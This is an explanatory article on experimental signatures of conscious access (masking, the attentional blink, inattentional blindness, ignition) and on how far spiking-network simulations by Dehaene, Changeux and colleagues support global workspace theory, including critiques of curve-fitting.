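# Reproducing the signatures of conscious access in artificial networks

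## Conscious access and the experiments that measure its limits

Conscious access is the state in which information is available to a person for report, reasoning and the control of action. Most of what a brain processes never reaches that state. Psychologists have several ways to keep people from noticing a stimulus that still reaches the eye and affects the brain, and whether people miss it depends in regular ways on timing and attention. Brain activity also seems to jump, rather than rise gradually, at the point where people begin to notice the stimulus. A signature of conscious access is a measurable pattern like these, in behaviour or activity, that in people accompanies the difference between noticing something and missing it. Since 2003 researchers have produced many of the same patterns in artificial networks that nobody claims are conscious, and they now report related effects in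 language models.

### Access, experience and the global workspace

A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when tasting coffee or having a toothache. Philosophers disagree about whether phenomenal consciousness amounts to anything beyond access. Experimenters can measure access fairly directly because it affects what people say and do, but they have no comparable measure of phenomenal consciousness. The experiments described here all rely on a report or a choice between responses, so they bear primarily on access.

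The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes its starting point as a brain full of fast, specialised processors, for functions such as vision, language and movement, that each work without awareness. According to the theory, information becomes consciously accessed when a system of limited capacity selects it and broadcasts it to many processors at once. These include the processors for speech production, which would explain why people can report what they are conscious of. Dehaene, Naccache and the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a neural version, the global neuronal workspace, in which the broadcasting is done by neurons with long-range connections, densest in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious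 of something is its entry into this workspace, "nothing more, nothing less", and that a machine could in principle be conscious in this sense. Their paper is a commentary on work by Anthropic researchers on the J-space, the set of internal representations that a language model is poised to put into words. A reader who thinks that phenomenal consciousness is a further fact can accept every experiment below and still reject the claim that consciousness is entry into the workspace.

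### Backward masking

In a masking experiment, a digit flashes on a screen for 16 milliseconds, long enough for a participant to see it if nothing follows. If letters appear around the digit's location soon enough afterward, the participant sees only the letters. Backward masking is this reduction in the visibility of a brief target caused by a second stimulus, the mask, shown just after it. The time from the onset of the target to the onset of the mask is the stimulus-onset asynchrony (SOA).

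Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, varied the SOA in six steps from 16 to 100 milliseconds and included trials with a mask but no digit. After each trial, the twelve participants decided whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5, guessing if necessary, and rated its visibility by moving a cursor along a scale from "not seen" to "maximal visibility". The share of trials rated as seen followed an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve. It changed little between 16 and 33 milliseconds, rose steeply between 33 and 66, and then flattened. The midpoint of the rise, which Del Cul and colleagues took as the threshold, averaged 43.9 milliseconds across participants (standard deviation 10.5). Accuracy in the number task gave nearly the same threshold, 40.8 milliseconds.

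The two measures did not agree on every trial. At SOAs of 50 and 66 milliseconds, participants who put the cursor at the "not seen" end still compared the digit with 5 more accurately than chance allows. Some information about the digit had evidently reached the processes that choose a response, even though participants did not report seeing it. Anyone who models masking therefore has to say which output of the network stands for "seen".

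### The attentional blink

In an attentional blink experiment, the participant watches a rapid stream of items in one place, usually about ten per second, and looks for two targets, T1 and T2. The attentional blink is the frequent failure to report T2 when it appears roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds after a T1 that the participant reported. *Good vibrations, bad vibrations* (Janson and Kranczioch, 2011) dates the first reports to 1987. Raymond, Shapiro and Arnell named the effect in 1992, and their experiment became the standard one.

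Ten people watched streams of black letters, each containing a single white one. They had to name the white letter (T1) and then say whether a black X (T2) had appeared. The X appeared in half of the trials, at any position from that of the white letter itself to eight letters later, and this distance is called the lag. The analysis included only trials with a correct T1, because a trial on which someone missed T1 cannot show how processing T1 affects detection of T2. In a control condition, the same people ignored the white letter and looked only for the X. They found it about 90% of the time at every lag, which shows that it was visible in the stream. When they did both tasks, they detected the X less than half of the time at lag 3, but detection recovered by lag 8. At lag 1, when the X directly followed the white letter, they found it in about 80% of trials. This effect, called lag-1 sparing,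 is hard to explain with any simple account in which T1 uses up a resource, since the shortage should be worst immediately after T1.

Grassi, Crotti and colleagues (2020), in *Two replications of Raymond, Shapiro, and Arnell (1992), The Attentional Blink*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could in Padua and again in Liverpool. The table gives the percentage of trials on which people detected the X after naming the white letter correctly. The 1992 percentages are converted back from coefficients that Grassi and colleagues derived from the original graph.

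| Lag | Approximate time after T1 in 1992 (ms) | Original, 1992 (10 people) | Padua (98 people) | Liverpool (29 people) | Padua, ignoring T1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 82 | 51 | 46 | 79 |
| 2 | 180 | 60 | 33 | 28 | 75 |
| 3 | 270 | 47 | 33 | 30 | 74 |
| 4 | 360 | 55 | 43 | 42 | 74 |
| 5 | 450 | 62 | 57 | 54 | 75 |
| 6 | 540 | 75 | 66 | 62 | 75 |
| 7 | 630 | 90 | 70 | 70 | 73 |
| 8 | 720 | 98 | 70 | 65 | 71 |

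All three groups show the dip and the recovery. In the replications, though, the whole blink comes about one lag earlier, overall accuracy is lower, and the sparing is smaller. Sparing was 30 percentage points in the original, by the replicators' measure, compared with 18 in Padua and 14 in Liverpool, where the margin of error included zero.

### Inattentional blindness

Masking and the blink both rely on fast, sparse displays. Inattentional blindness needs neither. It is the failure to notice a clearly visible but unexpected stimulus while attending to something else, and the best-known demonstration is a film of two teams passing basketballs. The viewer counts the passes of the team in white. Partway through, a woman in a gorilla suit walks in, faces the camera, thumps her chest and leaves after nine seconds on screen. Half of the observers who were counting the white team's passes missed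 her, as Simons, in *Failures of Awareness*, recounts of the experiment that he ran with Christopher Chabris in the late 1990s. Some viewers missed her while looking straight at her, according to Simons, in *But Did You See the Gorilla?*

*Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) built on films that Ulric Neisser made in the 1970s, in which a woman with an open umbrella crossed the court. Only six of 28 viewers reported her when they were following the players' passes, while viewers with no task always noticed her. If the viewers who missed her had seen her and then forgotten, they must have forgotten extraordinarily quickly. When Becklen and Cervone (1983) stopped the film while she was still halfway across the court, only 7% of viewers mentioned her, compared with 35% of those who watched to the end.

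For modelling, the factors that raise or lower the rate of noticing matter more than the rate itself. Simons and Chabris found that noticing depended on how similar the unexpected object was to the other objects in the display and on how hard the counting task was. Distance from the place people were attending to made no apparent difference. Lumen Learning's *Failures of Awareness*, another copy of Simons's chapter, explains that people who count the black team's passes notice the gorilla more often than those who count the white team's, because the gorilla is closer in colour to the black team. An experimenter gets only one good trial per person, because people expect another surprise once they have been asked "did you see anything else?" The human result is therefore a percentage of people, whereas masking yields a curve for each person. A modeller can reset a network and repeat the trial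 a thousand times, but must then decide what in the model corresponds to differences between viewers.

### Ignition, and two ways for a curve to be steep

The remaining signature, ignition, is a sudden, self-amplifying jump in brain activity from weak and local to strong, sustained and widespread. In the global neuronal workspace, ignition depends on recurrence, in which a network's activity feeds back into itself rather than passing in one direction as in a feedforward network. When distant areas excite one another, activity above a threshold reinforces itself and spreads, while activity below it dies away. Such a threshold is a bifurcation, a point at which a small change in input changes which stable states a system has.

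Del Cul and colleagues looked for ignition by recording voltages at the scalp during the masking task and averaging them over trials. Two early waves of response to the digit did not vary significantly with SOA, so the early visual cortex responded even to digits that participants did not see. Later waves grew as the SOA lengthened, but only the P3, a positive wave that peaked around 370 milliseconds after the digit, followed the same S-shaped curve as the visibility ratings. When the researchers held the SOA at 50 milliseconds and sorted trials by report, the responses on seen and unseen trials were similar until about 270 milliseconds and then diverged. However, unseen digits also evoked a weak P3-like response, larger than the response to a mask alone. Recordings from inside the skull gave similar results. In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, Gaillard, Dehaene and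 colleagues (2009) found that masked words set off activity in several cortical areas in ten patients, mostly within 300 milliseconds, and that this activity faded without coherent activity over long distances.

An S-shaped average is weaker evidence for ignition than it looks. Suppose that on any one trial the late activity is either low, at level L, or high, at level H, and that p(s) is the probability of the high level at stimulus strength s. The average over many trials is

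M(s) = L + p(s) × (H − L).

If p(s) is S-shaped, M(s) is S-shaped too. But a graded brain, in which every trial at strength s produces activity close to M(s), would have the same average curve as the all-or-none brain. If L = 0, H = 10 and the stimulus is at threshold, where p = 0.5, both brains average 5. In the all-or-none brain, half of the trials give activity near 0 and half near 10, while in the graded brain nearly all give activity near 5. The variance across trials is p(1 − p)(H − L)² = 25 in the all-or-none brain, but only the background noise in the graded one. Telling them apart therefore requires the distribution of single trials, which has two separate peaks in the all-or-none brain and a single peak in the middle in the graded one.

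Conversely, a brain whose responses are all-or-none will have a gradual average curve if p(s) rises slowly. Pooling data from several people has a similar effect, since twelve abrupt steps at different thresholds average out to a gradual slope.

Behavioural data are available for single trials, and they form two groups. The ratings that Del Cul and colleagues collected at intermediate SOAs clustered at the bottom and top of the scale, with a minimum about a quarter of the way up. In his 2026 lecture *La temporalité du traitement conscient*, Dehaene compares these with ratings of T2 in the attentional blink, which also form two clusters. But participants may treat a sliding scale as a yes-or-no question, so ratings alone do not establish whether brain activity also forms two groups. Averaged P3 curves do not establish this either, even when trials are sorted by report. If activity were graded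 and people said "seen" whenever it passed some cut-off, the "seen" trials would still have the higher average. The relevant evidence is a two-peaked distribution of brain activity across single trials at threshold, for which Dehaene and Naccache cite 2021 work by Sergent and colleagues. What these signatures mark in people is also disputed. In *Conscious Perception*, Salti, Harel and Marti (2018) doubt that conscious perception is a single event, and Young (2024), in *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?*, reports evidence that people who miss an unexpected object may keep some awareness of it.

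Two peaks in the distribution of activity across trials do not establish a bifurcation. A feedforward unit with a steep response curve will also produce them if its input varies enough, because few trials then land on the steep part of the curve. Activity that stays high after the input ends is better evidence of a self-sustaining state.

### What counts as reproducing a signature

A modeller who claims to have reproduced the attentional blink may mean only that the network's curve has the right shape, with a dip, a recovery and perhaps some sparing at lag 1. This is a modest claim, but specialists judge replications by a similar standard. When Grassi and colleagues showed their Padua results to experts on the blink, the eleven who answered rated them 6.4 out of 7 on average as a replication, although most of the individual percentages differed from the originals.

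Matching human detection rates can mislead, even though it seems a more demanding test, because those rates differ between studies. A network that detects T2 in 47% of trials at lag 3 matches the results from ten people in a 1992 study but not those from the 127 people whom Grassi and colleagues tested later. The fit also depends partly on how many milliseconds the modeller decides each simulation step represents.

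How the blink varies with conditions is harder to reproduce by tuning. The blink disappears when the participant ignores T1. Grassi and colleagues review earlier experiments in which the blink widens when the items come faster, and T2 becomes easy to detect if nothing follows it in the stream. Dehaene adds that when T1 is at the threshold of visibility, detection of T2 worsens only on trials where the person consciously perceives T1. Reproducing all of these effects with one setting of a network's parameters is considerably better evidence about its mechanism than closely fitting a single curve. Experimenters can also ablate a network, which means removing or silencing part of it to see what changes, and they can rarely do this with people.

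Researchers who build these networks do not claim that the networks are conscious, but that leaves open whether they are. Someone who simulates the attentional blink wants to explain an experimental curve, and the explanation can succeed or fail whether or not the simulation is conscious. Most people would find it absurd to call a handful of equations conscious, but the idea is harder to dismiss for a theorist who holds that broadcast in a workspace simply is conscious access. If a small program has the broadcast and shows the signatures, that theorist has to grant it rudimentary access or say what else is missing.

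If researchers build a network around a workspace and it misses second targets at the lags where people miss them, they have shown that a workspace is enough to produce the pattern. Whether the match also supports the theory that conscious access in people works this way depends on what the pattern requires, particularly on how easily a network without a workspace can produce it.

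## The case that a match supports workspace theory

Dehaene, Changeux and their colleagues argue that they first described the workspace for other reasons, and that simulations based on this description then produced several effects that psychologists had studied separately, including the attentional blink, the sharp threshold for seeing brief stimuli, and the failure to notice things while the mind is busy. They add that the theory yielded predictions that experiments could have contradicted. Dehaene and Changeux (2011) also compare the theory with brain measures that accompany conscious access, such as late amplification of sensory activity, synchrony between distant areas, and the ignition of a network joining prefrontal and parietal cortex.

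If the theorists settled the mechanism in advance, one network that reproduces several effects is better evidence for workspace theory than a separate, well-fitted model for each, because every additional effect is another test the mechanism could fail. The argument therefore depends on how much they had settled before the results came in, and on whether the same network with the same settings produces the different effects.

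### What the theorists had settled by 1998

Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, asked why people have to concentrate to subtract 9 from 37 but can see and move without effort, even though seeing and moving also require complex computation. They proposed that specialised processors handle the effortless tasks alone, while effortful tasks need workspace neurons to combine the processors in new ways. Two properties of their workspace became important later. Its neurons become active suddenly, as a coherent group, and this group inhibits the other workspace neurons, so the workspace holds only one representation at a time, whereas a local processor can hold several.

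Their simulation performed the Stroop task, in which a person sees a colour word printed in ink of a different colour and has to name the ink. The network had four input units for the words, four for the inks and four for the spoken names. The connections from words to names were stronger than those from inks to names, so the network needed workspace activity to name the ink but not to read the word. When the researchers switched the network from reading words to naming inks, it kept reading the words. Each error raised a vigilance signal and weakened the connections between active workspace units, so a different pattern could take over on the next trial. After about 30 trials, the workspace settled on a pattern that amplified the ink units and suppressed the word units.

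The workspace acted on the processors by multiplication. An excitatory unit's activity was

activity = sigmoid(a × F(d)),

where a is the input from below, d is the input from the workspace, and F runs from 0 to 2 and equals 1 when d is zero. The workspace could silence a unit's input or double it, but could not supply input that was missing.

The theorists had described the sudden, exclusive workspace five years before anyone used it to simulate the attentional blink, but the equations for that simulation came later. The Stroop network consists of abstract units, each standing for about 100 neurons, and it learns from reward, while the later networks consist of spiking neurons and do not learn. The theorists carried over only a set of principles, which left them a good deal of freedom in the details.

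Some of the theory's apparent successes also do not count as tests. Dehaene and Naccache's *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (2001) presents the workspace as a synthesis of three existing observations: much processing happens without consciousness, consciousness requires attention, and certain tasks, such as keeping information in mind for a long time, require consciousness. Since they designed the framework to fit these observations, its agreement with them adds no support.

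### How the simulated blink works

In *A neuronal network model linking subjective reports and objective physiological data* (2003), Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux turned the principles into a network of spiking neurons and applied it to the attentional blink. In *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* (2005), Dehaene and Changeux reused the architecture for a different purpose and specified it in detail. The numbers here come from the 2005 version.

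Each simulated neuron has a voltage that incoming currents raise or lower. Without input, the voltage drifts back to its resting level of −67 millivolts. When it reaches −48 millivolts, the neuron fires, passes a spike to its targets after a short delay, and resets. The network groups 80 excitatory and 40 inhibitory neurons into a thalamocortical column, a simplified block of cortex together with the part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with it. The network has four areas, A to D, with A closest to the senses and D at the top. Each area has one column for each of two stimuli, for a total of eight columns and 960 neurons.

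Signals travel up through fast synapses modelled on AMPA receptors and down through slower ones modelled on NMDA receptors. Both are receptors for the excitatory transmitter glutamate. A spike travelling up reaches the next area after about 3 milliseconds, and its effect fades within a few more. A spike travelling down takes 8 milliseconds to reach the area immediately below and 14 to get from D to A. Its effect fades much more slowly, with a time constant of 40 milliseconds, so feedback outlasts the signal that caused it.

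NMDA channels also depend on the voltage of the receiving neuron. In the simulation, the share of their conductance available at voltage V is

m(V) = 1 / (1 + 0.28 e^(−V/16.1)).

This comes to about 5% for a neuron at rest and 15% for one at the firing threshold, so the same feedback opens roughly three times as much conductance in a neuron that the stimulus has already brought close to firing. Like the multiplication in the Stroop network, the feedback mainly strengthens existing activity.

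When T1 appears, a current excites the thalamic neurons of its column in area A, and firing spreads up through areas B and C to D. The upper areas send excitation back down. If T1 was too brief or too weak, the activity dies out. If it lasted long enough, the returning excitation keeps the lower areas firing, they re-excite the upper ones, and the whole T1 assembly stays active for 200 to 300 milliseconds. This sustained activity is ignition in the model, and for brief presentations its duration does not depend on how long T1 was on screen.

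The T1 assembly also drives inhibitory neurons that suppress the columns for T2. As Janson and Kranczioch summarise the 2003 account, the two targets do not inhibit each other during early sensory processing, and the conflict starts only when T1 has entered the workspace. A T2 that arrives at this point still sets off an upward sweep, but its upper columns are inhibited and cannot return enough excitation to sustain it, so the activity for T2 ends almost as soon as the stimulus does.

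T1 eventually releases the workspace because its neurons adapt. Every spike adds a small conductance that pulls the neuron back towards rest and decays with a time constant of 200 milliseconds. At 50 to 100 spikes per second, the accumulated conductance after 200 milliseconds is about as large as the neuron's own leak, and the assembly can no longer sustain itself. A T2 that arrives after that ignites normally, so the length of the blink depends on how fast the modellers make the neurons adapt. Dehaene and Changeux acknowledge that the figure of 200 to 300 milliseconds follows from their choice of parameters and is only indicative. The network explains why a blink of limited length occurs, but its agreement with the human blink in milliseconds is not a separate success.

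### What the 2003 simulation matched

Sergent's doctoral thesis, *Dynamique de l'accès à la conscience* (2005), reprints a 2004 article in which she and Dehaene credit the simulation with two behavioural results. The workspace neurons' response to T2 was all-or-none, and the proportion of trials on which they responded depended on the lag.

The network fits a contrast that other researchers had already found in scalp recordings. Janson and Kranczioch report that when people miss T2, the early sensory waves are normal, and so is even the N400, a wave related to meaning, but the P3 is absent. In the theory, the earlier waves belong to the upward sweep and the P3 to ignition. The correspondence is loose, because the network cannot compute the meaning of a word and does not produce scalp recordings. Its readout is the average voltage of its excitatory neurons, and the theorists decide which part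 of that readout corresponds to which wave.

The mechanism also implies that feedback should increase activity in lower areas when T2 reaches the workspace, but brain imaging results are mixed. Several studies that Janson and Kranczioch review found more activity in early visual areas when people detected T2. Others found more activity in object-processing areas when people missed it, which one group attributes to the effort of processing a stimulus without enough attention.

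Lag-1 sparing does not belong on the list of matches. Neither the 2004 article's summary of the simulation nor Dehaene and Changeux's summary mentions it, and the mechanism does not easily explain it. At lag 1, people report both targets. T2 might escape the inhibition because its sweep begins before T1's ignition is fully established, but it is not obvious how a workspace that holds one representation at a time could hold both.

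Another difficulty is that the human attentional blink depends on another item following T2. The 2005 network has columns for only two stimuli, so nothing can follow the second one and overwrite it, yet the first still blocks it. A defender could reasonably answer that the brief input pulse already represents a stimulus cut short by a mask, but then the modeller has put in the trailing item's effect by hand.

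### A test of all-or-none visibility

If T2 either ignites the workspace or doesn't, then during the blink people should see T2 clearly on some trials and not at all on others, with few trials in between. If T1 only drains resources from T2, then T2 should look dimmer as the blink gets worse. Sergent and Dehaene tested these predictions in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?* (2004).

Ten participants watched streams in which a new item appeared every 86 milliseconds. T1 was either XOOX or OXXO, and T2, when present, was a French number word. A scale appeared 215 milliseconds after the onset of T2. The researchers argue that this was too soon for people to have seen the word and forgotten it. Participants rated the word's visibility by moving a cursor to one of 21 positions, and then said whether the middle letters of T1 were O or X. Each person completed 32 trials with T2 and 32 without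 it at every lag. In a separate session, they ignored T1 and only rated T2.

When participants performed both tasks, mean visibility was 73% at lag 1, 51.5% at lag 3 and 80% at lag 8. At lag 3, the lowest position on the scale received 21.7% of the ratings and the highest 21.4%, and the ratings did not cluster around the middle. Sergent and Dehaene modeled the distribution of ratings at each lag as a mixture of the ratings at lag 8 and the ratings on trials without T2. This mixture accounted for more than 91% of the variance at lags 1 to 6.

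A simple calculation suggests that the loss was not purely all-or-none. Mean visibility was 7% on trials without T2. If a share q of the lag 3 trials were just like lag 8 trials and the rest just like trials without T2, then

80q + 7(1 − q) = 51.5,

which gives q = 0.61. At lag 8, 49.3% of ratings were at the very top of the scale, so at lag 3 at least 0.61 × 49.3, or 30%, should have been there. The actual figure was 21.4%. Some of the words that people did see during the blink may therefore have looked a little less clear than usual, although pooling people who use the scale in different ways could also produce the gap.

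To check whether people treat such a scale as a yes-or-no question, Sergent and Dehaene asked ten people to rate the visibility of number words that lasted between 14 and 86 milliseconds before a mask replaced them, with no T1. The ratings formed a single cluster that moved gradually up the scale as the words lasted longer. In a third experiment, also with ten people, they combined the two manipulations, putting words of varying duration at lag 3 or lag 8. For words lasting 57 milliseconds at lag 3, ratings clustered at zero and at around 65% visibility. The upper cluster still moved with duration, and the blink added trials on which people saw nothing. Since the same people's ratings both split into two clusters and shifted gradually with duration in the same session, a habit of choosing the ends of the scale cannot explain the result.

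This is the best single piece of evidence in the case, but its support for the theory has limits. One is that accounts differ on whether the prediction came before the data. Dehaene and Changeux describe the experiment as verifying a prediction of their model, while Sergent's thesis introduces the 2003 simulation as a mechanism that could account for dynamics already observed. The all-or-none workspace of 1998 does predate the data, so the theorists had at least committed themselves to the general idea. Another limit is that, to get from the activity of workspace neurons to the position of a cursor, they also had to assume that people's ratings follow the workspace.

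The graded visibility ratings of masked words are also hard to reconcile with the theory. If crossing the ignition threshold makes a stimulus visible, masked words should also be either seen or unseen. Sergent and Dehaene suggest that longer exposure lets more parts of the word through, first a few features, then letters, then the whole, so that visibility rises in small steps that look smooth. They also note a possible jump between 29 and 43 milliseconds. Yet the ratings of masked digits in Del Cul and colleagues' experiment formed two clusters. Since the theory can accommodate both graded ratings and two clusters, neither experiment was much of a test of it.

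Finally, the result is evidence against gradual loss, but not specifically for the workspace. Sergent and Dehaene themselves say that the best psychological explanation is the two-stage model Chun and Potter proposed in 1995, in which the second stage accepts one item at a time and T2 is lost while waiting. The workspace offers a neural mechanism for that second stage, but models without a workspace can also include such a stage.

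### An ignited state that starts from within

Dehaene and Changeux also studied what the same architecture does without a stimulus. They gave every neuron an additional current to represent the systems in the brainstem and forebrain that release acetylcholine, noradrenaline and serotonin and keep the cortex awake. To control the network's vigilance, they varied this ascending neuromodulation from 0 to 2 microamperes per square centimetre (without the minus sign used in their equations).

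Fast oscillations appeared in the simulated columns when the dial reached a definite point, then grew steadily as it was turned up further. The dial also determined how long a stimulus had to last to ignite the network. At a setting of 1.0, 5 milliseconds could be enough. At 0.8 the stimulus needed 15 milliseconds, at 0.6 more than 30, and at still lower settings no stimulus succeeded, however long or intense. Dehaene and Changeux compare the lowest settings with sleep and the vegetative state, in which sounds activate the thalamus and auditory cortex but not the wider network.

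At a setting of 0.9, the network received the same 15-millisecond stimulus 100 times. The first burst of firing appeared on most trials. The second, which feedback produces, was either strong and prolonged or absent, so the distribution of its firing rates across trials had two separate peaks. A graded network would not show this single-trial pattern. Whether the network ignited depended on the phase of its ongoing oscillation when the stimulus arrived. The timing matches people less well. Average activity on ignited and failed trials diverged about 110 milliseconds after the stimulus, compared with about 270 milliseconds in the masking experiment by Del Cul and colleagues. Signals have less distance to cover in a network of four areas than in a brain, which may explain the difference, but the model still does not reproduce the delays of human perception.

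When the dial was at about 1.0 or higher, the network ignited without a stimulus. One assembly would fire strongly for 200 to 300 milliseconds, starting at the top in D and spreading down, the reverse of the order a stimulus produces. Above 1.2, these spontaneous ignitions came in a steady stream.

Dehaene and Changeux tested how spontaneous ignition affects perception by rerunning their simulation from the same starting state, which no experimenter can do with human participants. Because the simulation is deterministic, they could find a moment at which assembly 1 ignited spontaneously, then repeat the run with a stimulus for assembly 2 added. When the stimulus arrived during the spontaneous ignition, the activity it evoked rose through areas A and B, sometimes reached C and D, and faded. When it arrived after the ignition, it ignited the network as usual. When it arrived just before, it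 also ignited the network, and the spontaneous ignition never happened. The runs differed only in the stimulus and its timing, so in the model the internal state must have kept the stimulus from igniting the network when it arrived during the spontaneous ignition.

Dehaene and Changeux propose that this is what happens in inattentional blindness, and that a train of thought can keep people from noticing a stimulus as effectively as a counting task can. They expect the distracting thought to strongly activate prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex before the unexpected stimulus appears, and the stimulus then to evoke only a brief response in specialised areas. They could cite one brain-imaging study of inattentional blindness for the second prediction. Most of their support comes from the attentional blink, where the strength of parietal and frontal activity for the distracting task predicts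 how badly people miss the target.

The comparison with behaviour is much looser. Dehaene and Changeux did not simulate a counting task, vary the similarity of the unexpected object or produce a rate of noticing. Duration is a particular problem because the gorilla is on screen for nine seconds, while an ignited state lasts at most about a third of a second. A visible object should therefore have many chances to enter the workspace, and the players could keep it out only by occupying the workspace again and again. In the simulation, successive spontaneous ignitions activate the available assemblies in random order, and the model omits the reward-based evaluation that would select relevant stimuli. It can explain how a stimulus is missed for a few hundred milliseconds, but not why a viewer keeps missing the gorilla for several seconds.

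Another comparison in the same paper has curves for both people and the network. In an experiment that Robert Efron published in 1970, two observers judged all flashes below a critical duration to last about 130 milliseconds, and judged longer flashes accurately. In the network, any stimulus long enough to cause ignition produces at least about 230 milliseconds of activity, and the activity lasts longer only when the stimulus exceeds that duration. The curves have similar shapes but different durations. As far as the paper indicates, nobody built the network with Efron's data in mind, so this is the kind of unplanned agreement that the argument from unification needs. However, Dehaene and Changeux add that local processes in the visual system might cause the effect in people.

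### Where the settings came from

Dehaene and Changeux call the neuromodulatory current their only experimental variable, and *Assessing Consciousness* (2005), a summary that accompanied the paper, states that they changed no other input parameter. They also varied the stimulus, removed feedback connections and changed the speed of adaptation, but they kept the network the same for the main results. This supports the claim that one mechanism yields several effects, though it does not show how they arrived at that network.

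| Setting | Value in the 2005 network | Basis | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting voltage, time constants of the synapses | −67 mV at rest; NMDA effect decays over 40 ms | Copied unchanged from earlier models and a textbook | How long feedback outlasts its cause |
| Delays within a column | 2 to 8 ms | An earlier simulation of thalamus and cortex | The rhythm of about 40 cycles per second |
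| Feedback slower and more diffuse than feedforward signals | 8 to 14 ms, compared with 3 ms | Physiological observations, for the general pattern | The two successive bursts of firing |
| Strength of feedback between columns for the same stimulus | 0.05 mS/cm² | No source given for the value | Whether the network ignites, and at what stimulus duration |
| Inhibition between competing columns | 0.60 mS/cm², compared with 0.12 within a column | A simplifying assumption | The exclusion of the second stimulus |
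| Adaptation added by each spike | 0.01 mS/cm² | No source given for the value | How long ignition, and hence the blink, lasts |
| Neuromodulatory current | 0 to 2 µA/cm² | Varied by the researchers | Wakefulness, thresholds, spontaneous ignition |

Dehaene and Changeux took even the biological settings mostly from other people's models, not directly from recordings. They do not report tuning the remaining values to obtain the blink or the blocking. But ignition requires feedback above a certain strength, and when they weakened the feedback enough, no stimulus could ignite the network. Inhibition between competitors is five times as strong as inhibition within a column, which makes it hard for two representations to coexist. The theory already assumed this exclusivity in 1998, so it is not a finding of the simulation, which includes it and confirms that it is sufficient to produce the loss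 of the second target.

The two kinds of transition are less sensitive to such choices. Dehaene and Changeux got similar oscillations, and similar results for the full network, whether the neurons had a built-in rhythm or fired at random. When they disabled the downward connections, the sharp threshold and the second burst of firing both disappeared. They attribute the threshold to the loop between lower and upper areas.

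### Further predictions, and what the models leave out

The theory's supporters can point to risky predictions about experiments unrelated to the attentional blink. Because ignition depends on vigilance, Dehaene and Changeux expect sleep deprivation to raise the threshold for seeing brief stimuli. They suggest that nicotine, which acts on one of the ascending systems, might lower this threshold in people with schizophrenia. They also expect that cooling or inactivating distant association areas would weaken the second burst of firing in the visual cortex but not the first. This last prediction is easier to satisfy because they add that feedback takes many routes, so blocking some of them might only raise the threshold and not abolish ignition.

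A workspace that holds only one item at a time should also affect actions. When people have to respond quickly to two stimuli in close succession, their second response is late, an effect called the psychological refractory period. *A shared cortical bottleneck underlying Attentional Blink and Psychological Refractory Period* (Marti, 2011) traces both this delay and the attentional blink to one bottleneck. Dehaene (2026) presents the difference as whether the second stimulus's ignition has to wait, as in the refractory period, or collapses, as in the blink. The same theory then covers the blink and a large body of research on reaction times. This result would be stronger if the theory also predicted when the second stimulus will be delayed and when it will be lost.

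Later models with more realistic anatomy have added more detailed predictions. Measurements of brain tissue support one of these, Klatzmann's (2025) prediction about the ratio of NMDA to AMPA receptors across the cortex.

The theorists have been fairly careful about what their simulations represent. In 1998 Dehaene and colleagues called theirs "necessarily partial and incomplete", a minimal version restricted to one task and not an exhaustive description of a conscious workspace. In 2005 Dehaene and Changeux wrote that they did not expect their formal network to reproduce the exact properties of a real thalamocortical one. Each of its areas has a single column per stimulus, so it does not model the increasingly abstract processing along the real cortical hierarchy. They hoped to find properties that do not depend on the number of neurons or on the details.

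Dehaene and Changeux's network lacks the broadcast that, in the theory, makes information conscious, and this directly affects what a match can support. The network stops at area D and has no language, memory or motor system to receive the content. Dehaene and Changeux say that in a more complete model, ignition would spread beyond areas C and D and so broadcast the identity of the stimulus to many processors. Even without the broadcast, their network produces the threshold, the two-peaked responses and the exclusion of a second stimulus. These results depend on excitation that circulates between areas and inhibition between competing columns.

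## The case that a match confirms little

A network that broadcasts nothing can have a sharp threshold and shut out a second stimulus, so these effects may be easy to produce in systems without conscious access. Several critics conclude that the signatures are easy to reproduce and that doing so is weak evidence for any theory. Larissa Albantakis, who works on a rival to workspace theory, is cautious for a different reason. She thinks researchers can use simple models to check whether a theory is coherent and work out what it implies, but can test whether it is true only with evidence from people.

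### What a good fit leaves out

Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, objected to a common practice in experimental psychology. A theorist writes equations with free parameters (numbers that the theory does not fix), chooses the values that best fit the data, and presents the close fit as support for the theory. Roberts and Pashler argue that readers cannot judge that support without also knowing which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether the theory could have fitted every result that was plausible in advance.

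As Roberts writes in *Thorstein Veblen and Experimental Psychology*, on the website Science 2.0, "A too-flexible theory can fit anything." A polynomial with eight free coefficients is an extreme example. It passes exactly through all eight points on the standard graph of the attentional blink, one for each lag, but it would fit eight random points just as exactly, so we learn nothing about the blink from its perfect fit.

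The workspace network of 2005 is less flexible than that, but it can still be adjusted. If the human attentional blink lasted twice as long, slower adaptation in the simulated neurons could probably have matched it. Human detection rates also differ so much between studies that quite different simulated curves could all be said to match human data. The network does rule something out, because it does not easily produce lag-1 sparing, but people show lag-1 sparing, so this counts against the theory.

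How much a match should change anyone's mind depends on the rival explanations as well as on the theory. For a theory and a single rival, the rule is

odds after the result = odds before × P(result given the theory) / P(result given the rival).

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result under the theory divided by its probability under a rival. Suppose the two start with even odds, and the result has a probability of 0.9 under the theory. If it has a probability of 0.8 under the rival, the ratio is 1.125 and the probability of the theory rises from 50% to only 53%. If it has a probability of 0.2 under the rival, the ratio is 4.5 and the probability of the theory rises to 82%.

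A simulation supplies only part of this calculation. Psychologists had known about the attentional blink for years when Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux simulated it, so the simulation added nothing to what was known about how people behave in the task. It showed that a workspace mechanism can produce a blink, which is hard to tell from a verbal description. That helps estimate the top of the fraction, the probability of a blink in a network with a workspace. Estimating the bottom requires working out how likely a blink would be in a network without one.

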